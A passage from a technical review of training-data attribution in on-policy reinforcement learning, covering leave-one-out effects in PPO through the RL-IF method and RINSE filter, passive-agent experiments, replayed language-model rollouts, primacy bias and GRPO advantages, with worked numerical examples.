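Practitioners rarely know these limits for a PPO agent. A value for ρ would have to hold for all 320 neural network updates in a round and for every buffer the agent might collect. The agent's action probabilities help determine S, but only if the learner affects the data in no other way. D is even harder to determine because it requires the expected final outcome after each possible buffer. Estimating this would require repeating the rest of training from many different buffers, which could take more compute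 than removing the record and measuring the recollection effect directly.

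## Following one record through later rounds of PPO

In LunarLander, the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft gently. A record in which it steadied the craft can look harmful at the end of the round and still help the agent many updates later. *RL-IF* (Shixuan Liu, Cheng Tang and colleagues, October 2026) gives two such examples. The team removed each record from training and measured the effect over a growing number of rounds, called the horizon. They also found that one-round scores tend to be too high for records from late in an episode (one attempt at the task).

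If a record's effect changes sign over time, that change alone doesn't show which channel caused it. Over a longer horizon, removing the record affects more updates and more rounds of data. The measure changes too, because the team judges each effect with data from the policy at the end of the horizon.

*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by four of the same authors, covers only the update channel. It holds the later rollout buffers fixed, so it measures a fixed-log effect over several rounds. *RL-IF* lets the altered agent collect its own later buffers and is the most direct attempt so far to measure both channels in PPO.

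### The effect and the outcome

The team calls its target RL-LOO. They remove one occurrence of a record, continue training with newly collected data, and compare the outcome with that of the original run. A single comparison is one random draw, and averaging over many repeated runs gives the recollection effect. One occurrence is a smaller unit than in the one-round method of Hu and colleagues, whose scores cover all of a record's uses in the round.

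The outcome resembles Hu and colleagues' return target. The final policy collects one more buffer, and the team holds this buffer and its advantage estimates fixed. The outcome is

f(θ) = − average of Â · ln π(a | s)

over that buffer. The minus sign means that a record helped if its removal raises f. The team proves that, with exact advantages and a small change in the policy, f rises by about as much as expected reward falls.

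### Carrying a removed gradient forward

The method, RL-IF, estimates this effect without retraining. It tracks Δ, the change in the agent's parameters caused by removing the record, through every later update.

**The removed gradient.** Each update subtracts η/b times the sum of the gradients in a batch, where η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. Leaving out the record z adds its share back:

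Δ = (η/b) · ∇ℓ(z)

**The matrix A.** In the next update, the original and altered agents have slightly different parameters, so the same batch gives them slightly different gradients. The difference is approximately HΔ, where H is the average Hessian of the loss over the batch. After the update, the shift is therefore AΔ, with

A = I − ηH

This is the factor from the single-step removal formula in the first section. For the rest of the round in which the agent collected the record, the calculation needs only A, because the buffer is already full.

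**The matrix B.** In the next round, the altered policy collects different records. Let P(x) be the probability that the policy at the start of the round collects record x. The average gradient is then Σ P(x) ∇ℓ(x), and the calculation needs its rate of change as P shifts. The derivative of P is P times the derivative of ln P, so

derivative of Σ P(x) ∇ℓ(x) = Σ P(x) ∇ℓ(x) ∇ln P(x)ᵀ

This is the score-function identity. Its right-hand side is an average over records that the *original* policy collects, so the recorded buffer is enough to estimate it. The matrix is

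B = −η · average over the batch of ∇ℓ(x) ∇ln P(x)ᵀ

The policy at the start of the round collects the whole buffer, so B always multiplies the shift at that point, Δ₀. Each update in a later round therefore changes the shift from Δ to

AΔ + BΔ₀

After the last update, the score is the dot product of ∇f and the final shift. The update channel acts through A and the collection channel through B. *RL-IF* calls these channels the optimisation effect and the sampling effect. The full score includes both, and setting B to zero gives the update-only score.

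The recursion is an approximation for small changes. The team bounds its error by assuming smoothness and a limit on total learning in the remaining rounds. They leave out the randomness of batches.

### An example with one parameter

This example uses a two-armed bandit learner whose only parameter is θ, the log-odds of pulling arm 1. Its loss on a pull is −r · ln π(a), where r is the reward. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and arm 0 gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4. Each round has four pulls and one update, with a learning rate of η = 2.

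The learner starts at θ = 0, so p = 1/2. In the first round it gets one rewarded pull of each arm and two unrewarded pulls. The two rewards push θ equally in opposite directions, so it stays at 0. The gradient for the rewarded pull of arm 1 is −(1 − p) = −0.5, so removing that pull shifts θ by (2/4) × (−0.5) = −0.25.

In the second round the learner pulls each arm twice. Both pulls of arm 1 pay and neither pull of arm 0 does, which raises θ to 0.5. The two matrices are now single numbers:

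- The second derivative of the loss is r · p(1 − p), which averages 0.125 over the batch. A is therefore 1 − 2 × 0.125 = 0.75.
- For each paid pull of arm 1, ∇ℓ is −0.5 and ∇ln π is 0.5, so their product is −0.25. The average over all four pulls is −0.125, and B is 0.25.

The update-only estimate of the final shift is 0.75 × (−0.25) = −0.1875, close to the −0.188 given by direct calculation when the altered learner trains on the recorded second batch. The full estimate is (0.75 + 0.25) × (−0.25) = −0.25, close to the directly calculated average of −0.254 when the altered learner collects a new second batch.

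The altered learner is less likely to pull arm 1, so each rewarded pull of that arm in the recorded batch raises the arm's log-odds by more, which reduces the difference by a quarter. When the altered learner collects its own data, it also gets fewer rewarded pulls of arm 1, which widens the difference again.

### Scoring every record in one backward pass

Carrying a separate Δ forward for each record would take one pass per record. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) avoids this for fixed datasets by working backwards. The method saves the parameters, learning rate and batch at every step, then retraces the run from the end while updating a single vector. RL-IF adds the collection channel to this procedure.

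The vector U begins as ∇f at the final parameters. It measures how much the outcome would change if the parameters moved slightly at the current point in training. Going backwards through the updates of each round, the algorithm

1. scores each record in the batch as the dot product of U and (η/b) · ∇ℓ,
2. adds BᵀU to a running total for the round,
3. replaces U with AᵀU.

When the calculation reaches the start of the round, it adds the running total to U and moves to the previous round. It doesn't need to store A or B. Multiplying by A requires a Hessian-vector product, which takes about as much computation as a few gradients, and multiplying by B requires only products of vectors.

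In the bandit example, let the outcome be the final p. Its slope at θ = 0.5 is 0.235, so U starts at 0.235. A paid pull of arm 1 in the second round scores 0.235 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.059. Passing back through the second round multiplies U by 0.75 + 0.25, so it stays at 0.235. One more multiplication for each first-round pull gives −0.059 for the paid pull of arm 1, +0.059 for the paid pull of arm 0 and 0 for the unpaid pulls. Without B, U would fall to 0.176, and the first-round paid pulls of arms 1 and 0 would score −0.044 and +0.044.

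### Two things that B leaves out

In a real environment, P(x) is the probability of reaching a situation and taking a particular action there. The probability of reaching the situation depends on every earlier action in the episode, so the team replaces ∇ln P(x) with ∇ln π(a | s), which covers only the choice of action in that situation. B then includes the effect of an altered agent turning left more often at a given junction, but not the effect of it visiting different squares afterwards.

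Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) made a similar simplification in deriving a forerunner of PPO in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. A new policy's expected reward is hard to optimise because it depends on how often that policy visits each situation. They therefore used the old policy's visit frequencies and limited how much the new policy could differ from the old one.

The formula for B also omits a change in the weights in the PPO loss. PPO weights each sampled action by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. If the altered agent picks an action less often, each instance of it gets a larger weight. For a given situation and fixed advantages, the changes in frequency and weight cancel on average, as long as no penalty or clipping interferes, but the formula includes only the change in frequency.

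In the bandit example, replacing the logarithm with PPO's ratio changes A to 1 and leaves B at 0.25. The update-only estimate is then −0.25 and the full estimate is −0.3125. The true average shift with new data is still −0.254, so adding B makes the estimate worse. In PPO, the size of B therefore does not establish the size of the collection effect.

### When the sampling part is small

*RL-IF* includes a theorem that limits the sampling part relative to the optimisation part. Number the rounds after the removal from 1 to H. Let Aₕ be the matrix that carries a shift through round h by the update channel alone, and let Cₕ be the matrix that includes both channels. Then

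‖C_H … C₁ − A_H … A₁‖ ≤ (e^α · H^α − 1) · ‖A_H‖ … ‖A₁‖

α = G · √L · η₀ / (1 − η₀Λ)²

where ‖·‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch any vector. The theorem assumes that

- no gradient is longer than G,
- the curvature of the loss is never more than Λ,
- the mean square of ∇ln P is at most L,
- the learning rate in round h is η₀/(Mh), where M is the number of updates per round, and η₀Λ is below 1.

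The proof shows that round h can increase the gap by at most a fraction α/h. The sum of 1/h over H rounds is at most 1 + ln H, so the gap grows slowly when α is small. With α = 0.01, the limit is 2.6% after 5 rounds and 5.8% after 100. With α = 1, the limit is 1,260% after 5 rounds, which is too large to be useful.

The gap between the fixed-log effect and the recollection effect stays small mainly because the learning rate falls. In the earlier 100-round bandit, which had a constant step size of 0.01, the fixed-log effect left out more than 60% of the recollection effect. With a step size of 0.01/h in later round h, it would leave out only about 5%. The proof in *RL-IF* also gives a bound for other schedules. If each round can add a fraction ρ to the gap, the bound after H rounds is (1 + ρ)ᴴ − 1, so it can grow exponentially with a constant learning rate. A ρ of 0.05 gives a bound of about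 1,050% after 50 rounds. Like the small-step bound that Rege proved for bandits, the theorem covers runs in which little learning remains after the removal.

The theorem doesn't cover the team's test on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The team measured a curvature of 2,400 there and used a learning rate of 0.0001. PPO made 20 passes over each buffer, so it made at least 20 updates per round. η₀ was therefore at least 0.002 and η₀Λ at least 4.8, but the theorem requires η₀Λ to be below 1. The team also trained with Adam, an optimizer similar to AdamW, while the derivation assumes plain gradient descent.

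Even where the assumptions hold, the bound compares the gap with the largest shift the updates could carry. But the updates may almost erase the shift from a particular record, in which case the sampling part can be most of what remains.

### Why single removals are hard to measure

To check a score, an engineer has to remove the record, train again and measure the change. Removing one record out of thousands barely changes the final policy, but two runs with the same data can differ a lot. Suppose removal changes the outcome by 1% of the standard deviation between runs. The engineer would need about 80,000 independent runs with the record and 80,000 without it to get a standard error of half the effect.

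The problem exists for fixed datasets too, as *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes in its review of earlier work. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) measured removal effects for 1,000 pairs of training and test images from MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The mean p-value was 0.76, so most effects could not be distinguished from the randomness of training. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs of a small language model to measure 50 single removals.

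The *LoRIF* runs shared their starting parameters and data order, which cancels much of the noise. Sharing random numbers helps less when a learner collects its own data, because once the altered agent picks a different action, the two episodes diverge and their later random events no longer match.

For this reason the *RL-IF* team mostly removed large groups of records and used the LDS, which assumes that the effects of single records roughly add up. Noise also pulls the LDS towards zero. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* gives the size of this pull for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

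measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of training runs per group, and λ is the variance between runs divided by the variance between groups. For an image classifier, λ was about 3.4, so with five runs per group, variation between runs would lower the correlation by 23%. If λ were 100 for an RL agent, this variation would still lower the correlation by half with 32 runs per group.

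### Ant and HalfCheetah

In the main test, the team trained agents on Ant and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, for two consecutive rounds. They drew 100 random groups of 4,096 samples, removed one group at a time, and retrained 32 times per group, with the altered policy collecting new data for the second round. They repeated this with three seeds, for a total of 9,600 training runs per task. The table gives the LDS with standard errors.

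| Score | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 ± 0.058 | −0.063 ± 0.032 |
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 |
| RL-IF, update-only | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 |
| RL-IF, full | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 |

Following the shift through later updates clearly helped, at least compared with random scores. Adding B changed almost nothing. Noise can't explain why the two versions of RL-IF agree, because noise lowers both correlations by the same factor.

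The agreement shows that B, as the team calculates it, hardly changes the ranking of the groups, but it is weaker evidence about the collection channel itself. With two rounds, the altered policy collects data only once, so a change in data cannot build up. B also leaves out changes in the situations that the agent visits. With a correlation of about 0.2, the scores account for only 4% to 5% of the variation in measured effects. Some of the rest is noise, but some may be a collection effect that neither version captures. Removing the same groups twice, once with the later buffer fixed and once with a new one, would measure the collection effect without relying on B.

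Low correlations are common for fixed datasets as well. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed random 1% subsets from the training data of an image classifier. Existing methods reached an LDS of about 0.25, and their method reached 0.96. They fixed all the randomness in training and computed the exact derivative of the outcome with respect to each example's weight. This method requires a training process that responds smoothly to small changes. An agent that picks from a few discrete actions doesn't respond smoothly when its random numbers are fixed, because a tiny change in its parameters either leaves an action unchanged or switches it to another.

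The optimiser probably lowered the scores too, since both agents trained with Adam. Deng and colleagues trained a small image network with AdamW at the learning rate used here, 0.0001. Estimates from a formula that assumed plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.12 with the true effects, compared with 0.51 for estimates from one that accounted for AdamW.

### FrozenLake

In FrozenLake, the four-by-four grid with holes, the team did measure single removals. They used a horizon of two rounds, let the altered agent collect new data, and estimated the effects from 256 training runs. The correlations with the measured effects were:

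| Score | Correlation, with standard error |
|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.538 ± 0.165 |
| RL-IF, update-only | 0.461 ± 0.161 |
| RL-IF, full | 0.687 ± 0.041 |

The full score beats the update-only score by 0.226. This is the best evidence in *RL-IF* that the collection channel matters in PPO, but it is not strong. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.17, so chance could easily produce a gap this large. The three scores probably share seeds, which could make the comparison more precise. TracIn, which ignores both channels after the record's own update, also did slightly better than the update-only score.

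To explain why B helped here and not on the robots, the team measured the quantities in the theorem.

| Task | Curvature Λ | √L | Learning rate η | η√L/Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.005 | 0.0092 |
| HalfCheetah | 65 | 12.0 | 0.0001 | 0.000018 |
| Ant | 2,400 | 12.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0000005 |

The last column is about 18,000 times larger for FrozenLake than for Ant, which fits the results. But the ratio in that column doesn't come from the theorem, where more curvature *raises* the limit on the sampling part instead of lowering the ratio. The size of B depends on η√L and the length of the gradients, and η√L is only about ten times larger for FrozenLake. Nearly all of the remaining difference comes from dividing by the curvature.

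Three tasks are also too few to isolate a cause. FrozenLake had the lowest curvature and the highest learning rate, and it was the only task trained with plain gradient descent, which the formula assumes. The team describes its finding as specific to the settings it studied and leaves open when the sampling part becomes the larger of the two.

With the later buffers held fixed, RL-IF's scores correlated strongly with the measured effects of removing single records, and the correlation fell only slowly as the horizon grew from one round to five. TracIn matched the measured effects at one round but not at longer horizons. RL-IF is therefore a good estimate of the fixed-log effect over a few rounds, but its accuracy for the recollection effect is much less certain.

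### RINSE

The team used the scores to build a filter called RINSE. It works on a window of up to five rounds:

1. The agent trains normally, and the window ends early if its average reward falls.
2. RINSE computes update-only scores for every record in the window, with the last policy as the reference.
3. It removes a set share of the records with negative scores, starting with the most negative.
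4. It returns the agent to the policy it had at the start of the window and trains it again on the recorded buffers, without the removed records.

The agent then starts the next window with the retrained policy. The share removed was 10% in four of the six tasks, 5% in BipedalWalker and 50% in FrozenLake. The team chose these values for IIF, the one-round filter, not for RINSE.

According to the paper, RINSE needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average than standard PPO to reach the same performance. The figures for the six tasks average slightly more, about 44%:

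| Task | Data needed, relative to PPO | Time needed, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 75% | 103% |
| HalfCheetah | 45% | 64% |
| LunarLander | 50% | 90% |
| BipedalWalker | 47% | 68% |
| Hopper | 64% | 89% |
| FrozenLake | 54% | 116% |

RINSE used less data than IIF on every task and had the highest peak reward, although IIF's peak was almost as high on LunarLander. On Ant, RINSE's peak was 1,643, compared with 862 for IIF and 734 for standard PPO, but its standard error was 409 with only three seeds. The savings in time were smaller because scoring and retraining made each round take 62% to 128% longer. RINSE was slower than standard PPO on Ant and FrozenLake, and slower than IIF on LunarLander.

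Some of the improvement came from the rule that ends a window when reward falls. With a fixed window, training on Ant and BipedalWalker was slow and erratic. Lengthening the window stopped helping at about five rounds. The team expects very long windows to work less well because the recorded data come from policies increasingly different from the one in training. On HalfCheetah, removing half or all of the negative-scored records gave a lower final reward than removing none.

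We can learn little about the collection channel from RINSE's success, because both its scores and its retraining leave that channel out. The scores set B to zero. In the retraining, the altered agent trains on buffers that the unfiltered agent collected, even in the fifth round of a window, where an agent trained on filtered data from the start would have collected different data. RINSE therefore predicts the effect of removing records from a fixed log and then removes them from that same log, so its scores can be accurate for this purpose however large the collection effect is. The filtered policy then collects the next window's data, which may be better as a result, but RINSE doesn't estimate that benefit when selecting records to remove.

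## Agents trained on data that another agent collected

An agent that learns only from another agent's data has an update channel but no collection channel. Researchers have used such agents to study learning separately from data collection. Their experiments compare whole streams of data, so they don't measure the leave-one-out effect of a single observation. But they do show what can happen over a long training run when a learner trains on data that a different learner collected. That helps interpret a fixed-log effect, since the altered learner there also trains on another learner's data.

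### Two agents and one stream of data

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked pairs of kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movement. Only the kitten in control developed adequate vision. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney set up a similar arrangement for agents that play Atari games.

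Their agents used Double DQN rather than PPO. In Double DQN, a network estimates the value of each action, which is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking it. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but occasionally takes a random one. It stores its last million experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random batches of them.

In the tandem experiment, an active agent plays and trains as usual. A passive agent with the same architecture but different random starting parameters trains on the same batches in the same order, and plays only in tests. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average. In about 12 games, the passive agent greatly overestimated the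 value of some actions, and these errors grew during training.

For example, suppose action A always gives a reward of 1 and action B always gives 0. The active agent prefers A, so the data contain only A. The passive agent happens to start with an estimate of 1.2 for B. It learns that A is worth 1, but nothing in the data corrects its estimate for B, so in tests it takes B and gets 0. If it collected its own data, it would take B, get 0 and lower its estimate.

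A few random choices of B in the data would also correct this error. But a neural network produces all its values from shared parameters, so training on A can shift the value of B and create a new error.

### Narrowing down the cause

Ostrovski and colleagues considered three possible causes. The data might contain too few examples of unusual actions. The network might generalise wrongly to those actions. The third candidate was bootstrapping, in which the agent trains its values towards targets that include its own estimates of later rewards, so that errors can feed on themselves. The team changed one part of the experiment at a time:

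| Change | Result for the passive agent |
|---|---|
| It uses the active agent's targets | The gap shrinks only slightly |
| The active agent takes more random actions | The relative gap shrinks substantially |
| It trains from a larger replay buffer | It usually still falls behind, but later |
| It makes more updates on the same data | It does worse |
| It learns to copy the active agent's values | The gap shrinks greatly and closes in some games |
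| It shares all but the last layer of the active agent's network | It does as well as the active agent |
| 10% to 20% of its data come from its own play | The gap shrinks substantially |
| Half of its data come from its own play | The gap disappears |

Training the passive agent on the active agent's targets stopped it from overestimating values relative to the active agent, but most of the performance gap remained. Bootstrapping therefore makes the passive agent's errors larger but is not their main cause.

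In a second design, the team trained one agent normally, made an exact copy of it and froze the original. The copy then trained only on new play from the frozen original. It started with a good policy and data from that same policy, but its performance collapsed rapidly in all but the easiest games. The collapse was slower when the copy trained on the original's last replay buffer, which held play from many versions of the policy.

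The copy's performance also collapsed when it learned only to predict the rewards that followed each recorded action, without bootstrapping. Its predictions became accurate for common actions, but its errors on rare actions were still large enough to ruin a policy that picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that interaction supplies data and also helps an agent correct its errors, which they call "learning from your own mistakes". When an active agent overestimates an action's value, it tries that action and so collects the experience that corrects the error.

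### The same test with a learned world model

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on episodes that the model simulates. One might expect such an agent to cope better with another agent's data, because the environment works the same way whoever explores it.

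The team used 31 tasks, mostly simulated robots and simple games. Besides tandem agents, they trained passive agents that sampled from the active agent's complete buffer from the start. Both kinds often did worse than the active agent. Exceptions included a simplified Space Invaders, where the passive agent learned faster than the active one.

In a maze task, only the active agent reached the goal. The median number of times the training data included a place on an agent's final path was 650 for the active agent, 54.5 for the passive agent and 37 for the tandem agent. The two agents trained offline had moved into places where their world models had little training data and made large errors.

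Errors in the world model explained only part of the tandem agent's worse performance. Even with an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step, it still did worse than the active agent, by a little on some tasks and a lot on others.

A small amount of self-collected data again helped passive agents, and adding 10% brought them up to the level of active ones. Agents that collected their own data only when their world model made unusually large errors achieved similar results with an average of 5.67% self-collected data. Data from an agent rewarded for exploring also helped. Training only on the second half of the active agent's buffer, collected when that agent was most skilled, made the results worse because those data covered fewer situations.

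Tandem agents did worse even when their initial parameters differed only slightly from the active agent's. This is the most important finding for leave-one-out effects because removing one observation also creates a slight difference in parameters.

### Language models trained on archived rollouts

Language models can fail in the same way. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every rollout from 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. They then restarted from the same initial model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and repeated the same updates on the saved rollouts. Accuracy on a set of test problems rose at first and then fell to nearly zero by step 100, although in principle the repeated updates should have reproduced the original run exactly. Reweighting each token by its probability under the models from the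 two runs, with a cap on the weights, delayed the sharp drop until about step 600.

Sheng and colleagues suggest that small numerical differences start the divergence and the baseline makes it grow. The baseline is the model's average reward on a prompt, which the algorithm subtracts from the reward of each answer. This subtraction doesn't change the average update when a model trains on its own answers, but when it trains on another model's answers, the subtraction pushes it away from that model. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the original model gives the first with probability 0.6 and the replayed model with probability 0.5. On average, the baseline part of the update lowers the replayed model's log-odds of the first answer in proportion to the 0.1 difference, which widens the gap.

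If tiny numerical differences can cause a collapse, removing almost any observation might do so too. Anyone measuring a long fixed-log effect by retraining would then find that every observation looks essential, although the real cause would be that the altered learner no longer collects its own data. A control run with an equally small random change and no removal would reveal the problem. The problem may not arise over short periods, since *RL-IF*'s scores matched the measured effects well over five rounds of PPO with fixed buffers.

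Sheng and colleagues avoided the collapse by having the model imitate the archive. They went through the batches in the original order and made one update for each, raising the probability of every saved answer, right or wrong, without using the rewards. In the two-answer example, this raises the log-odds of the first answer in proportion to the same 0.1, so it closes the gap. On four benchmarks, the imitating model's accuracy differed from the original's by an average of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. In the Atari experiments, the passive agent also did much better when it copied the active agent's values.

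But successful imitation does not show how each rollout affected the original run. Imitation makes a wrong answer more likely even though reinforcement learning made it less likely. The leave-one-out effect of that answer can therefore have opposite signs in the two procedures, even if the final models perform equally well.

The order of the batches also mattered. When the team replayed them in reverse, accuracy on the mathematics test rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to about 57% as the model reached the earliest rollouts. Training repeatedly on the last batch alone was often enough to recover the final performance. On a set of logic puzzles, the starting model was 71.9 points behind the final one. After imitating only the last of the 1,000 batches, it was 0.9 points behind, compared with 0.3 after imitating all of them. A smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, needed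 more batches on school mathematics. It ended 5.2 points behind with the last batch and 0.9 behind with the last 50.

The puzzle result shows the difference between the two effects at a large scale. With the archive fixed, an imitating model trained without the first 999 batches scores about 0.6 points lower. But if the original model had learned nothing from those batches, it would have written the last batch with the skill of the starting model. The first 999 batches mattered mainly because they improved the model that wrote the last one, and removing them from a fixed archive does not measure that effect.

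Sheng and colleagues also trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rollouts. On two mathematics benchmarks, it did about as well as a model trained on new answers from the larger model's final version. According to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a model that trains on its own rollouts encounters failures that occur only in those rollouts, but this training doesn't reliably teach it useful behaviour outside its current range.

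### When early experiences spoil later learning

An agent's first few experiences can do lasting damage to its learning. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that overfit their early data and then fail to learn properly from later data.

Their most extreme test used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains a policy and action values from a replay buffer. An agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 experiences, then made 100,000 updates on them before normal training resumed. It never recovered, even after collecting almost a million new experiences. An ordinary agent also learns from its first 100 experiences, so the harm came from how many times the agent trained on them, not from unusual content.

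This test can't show which channel caused the harm, because the affected agent also collected all its later data. In a second experiment that separates the channels better, the team trained a SAC agent with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its buffer to an agent with new random parameters, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected useful data but could not learn from them, which suggests that the update channel caused the failure.

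The new agent also kept collecting its own data, so the experiment doesn't show that the old buffer alone was sufficient. Collecting its own data let the new agent try the actions it overestimated and correct its errors, which may explain why it succeeded with another agent's data while the passive Atari agents failed.

Nikishin and colleagues also describe a vicious circle in which an overfitted agent collects worse data, which makes recovery harder. This effect of the collection channel is plausible, but neither experiment measures it separately. An experiment could do so by adding a healthy agent's later experiences to the affected agent's buffer and checking whether the affected agent recovers.

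As a remedy, they periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to random values but keep the buffer of data that earlier policies collected. For SAC they reset the whole network, which erases the effect of past updates on the parameters. The table gives average scores on ten movement tasks, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
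|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

With more updates per step, the agent trains on each experience more times. Without resets, its score fell steadily as updates per step increased, but with resets it did best at 32 updates per step. Resets appeared to hurt at one update per step, although the confidence intervals overlap. Resets also helped two algorithms that learn from images. When the team emptied one algorithm's buffer at each reset, that algorithm had to learn almost from scratch.

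### The influence of a stored experience

An agent with a replay buffer trains on old experiences more times than new ones. In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained SAC agents with four updates per step and 256 experiences per update. At that rate, an agent that samples evenly from a growing buffer uses an experience from step 5,000 about 5,800 times by step 1.5 million, and one from step 750,000 about 710 times.

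Hiraoka and colleagues define the leave-one-out effect by deleting an experience from the final buffer and training a new agent on the rest. This removes every occurrence of the experience and leaves the rest as recorded, so the result is a fixed-log effect. The definition also compares an agent trained offline with one that collected its own data. Given the results for passive agents, the new agent might do worse than the original even if nothing were deleted. Comparing the new agent with one trained offline on the complete buffer would avoid this problem.

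PIToD estimates an experience's effect on an agent without retraining the agent. The policy and the action values each come from a set of 20 small networks. Each experience has a random mask that switches off about half of these networks, so only the others train directly on that experience. To estimate how the agent would behave without the experience, PIToD flips the mask and uses the networks that didn't train directly on it.

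In early tests, the effect of a single experience was negligible, so the team gave one mask to each group of 5,000 consecutive experiences. They estimated that retraining for every group would take about 462 days on the largest task, compared with about one day for PIToD.

They didn't run this retraining, so they couldn't compare the estimates with measured effects. Instead, they checked whether networks that had trained on an experience fitted it better than networks that hadn't. This was true of more than 90% of experiences for the action values, and of more than 70% to 90% for the policy, depending on the task. The check shows that the masks separate the networks to some extent, but not that PIToD correctly predicts how removing an experience changes the agent's reward.

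Older experiences tended to have the largest effects on how well the networks fitted the action values. Hiraoka and colleagues connect this to the primacy bias. Older experiences also occurred more often, which probably contributes.

The separation is also incomplete. Two random masks agree on about half of the networks, so flipping one group's mask also removes part of the influence of other groups. The agent uses all 20 networks when it acts, so a group can also affect which experiences enter the buffer later. Networks that never trained on the group still train on those later experiences, so PIToD does not remove the group's influence through data collection.

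The team also used the masks to repair agents. They ran ten agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. For each of the two with the lowest returns, they tried the flipped masks and kept the one that gave the highest return. This raised the average return from about 1,000 to over 3,000. Some of the harmful experiences involved stumbling or falling. But a run on Hopper had up to 125 groups, and the best of that many combinations of networks might beat the full set even if no group had been harmful. Trying the same number of random masks that belonged to no group would show how much of the improvement came from removing experiences. Choosing a mask by its return also took up to 3 million extra steps in the environment.

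## Language models that learn from their own answers

In reinforcement post-training, "one training example" can mean a prompt or one of the model's answers to it. Removing a prompt also removes every answer the model would have written to it. Removing only one answer leaves the prompt in the training set, so the model answers it again later, without having learned from the removed answer.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained models on 1,209 mathematics problems. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 problems and trained on each answer once. Over 2,000 steps, a problem comes up about 212 times and gets about 1,700 answers, so removing a problem takes far more out of training than removing a single answer. Either removal also changes the answers the model later writes to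 other problems.

### Removing one answer from a group

Wang and colleagues mostly used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO has a second network that predicts the reward, but GRPO compares the answers to the same prompt with one another:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

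The effect of removing the correct answer depends on whether we recalculate the advantages of the other three. If we only set the correct answer's learning weight to zero, the wrong answers keep their advantages of −0.58. The model still learns from the correct answer indirectly, because those advantages were calculated by comparing the wrong answers with it. If we also recalculate the advantages, the remaining rewards are all 0, so every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect on the policy.

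Removing a wrong answer also changes the advantages of the other answers. With rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the advantages are 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so training now reinforces the correct answer less and discourages each remaining wrong answer more. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) say they score answers under PPO instead of GRPO because of this dependence within groups.

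The formula also shows which prompts teach the model most. If a is the model's success rate on a prompt and the group is large, the average update is proportional to

√(a(1 − a)) · (average gradient for correct answers − average gradient for wrong answers)

where each gradient is that of the log-probability of an answer. The square root is 0 if the model always fails or always succeeds, and largest if it succeeds half the time. *Behavior Injection* (2025) takes the one-step influence of a prompt under GRPO and finds that it depends mainly on the success rate and on a coefficient for how strongly training on each answer affects a target answer.

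Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on worked answers supplied by someone else, doesn't depend on success in this way. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023), reinforcement learning changed rewards less on prompts where the model's rewards had varied little before training, while supervised fine-tuning changed them more evenly across prompts.

### How one success leads to others

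A rare success can affect how soon the model gets another one. Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time, and learning from one correct answer would raise this to 4%. The chance that its next group of eight answers includes a correct one is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%, without the update and 1 − 0.96⁸, or about 28%, with it. If nothing else changed the success rate, the model would need an average of 6.7 more groups on this problem to get one with a success without the update, and 3.6 with it. Until then, every group for this problem contains only failures and has no effect.

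The fixed-log effect misses this delay, because the later correct answers stay in the data.

The delay almost disappears for problems of medium difficulty. If training on one answer raises the success rate from 50% to 51%, a group of eight answers has about a 99% chance of including both correct and wrong ones, before and after the change. The collection channel should therefore matter most for the first few successes on hard problems.

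### Training on a single problem

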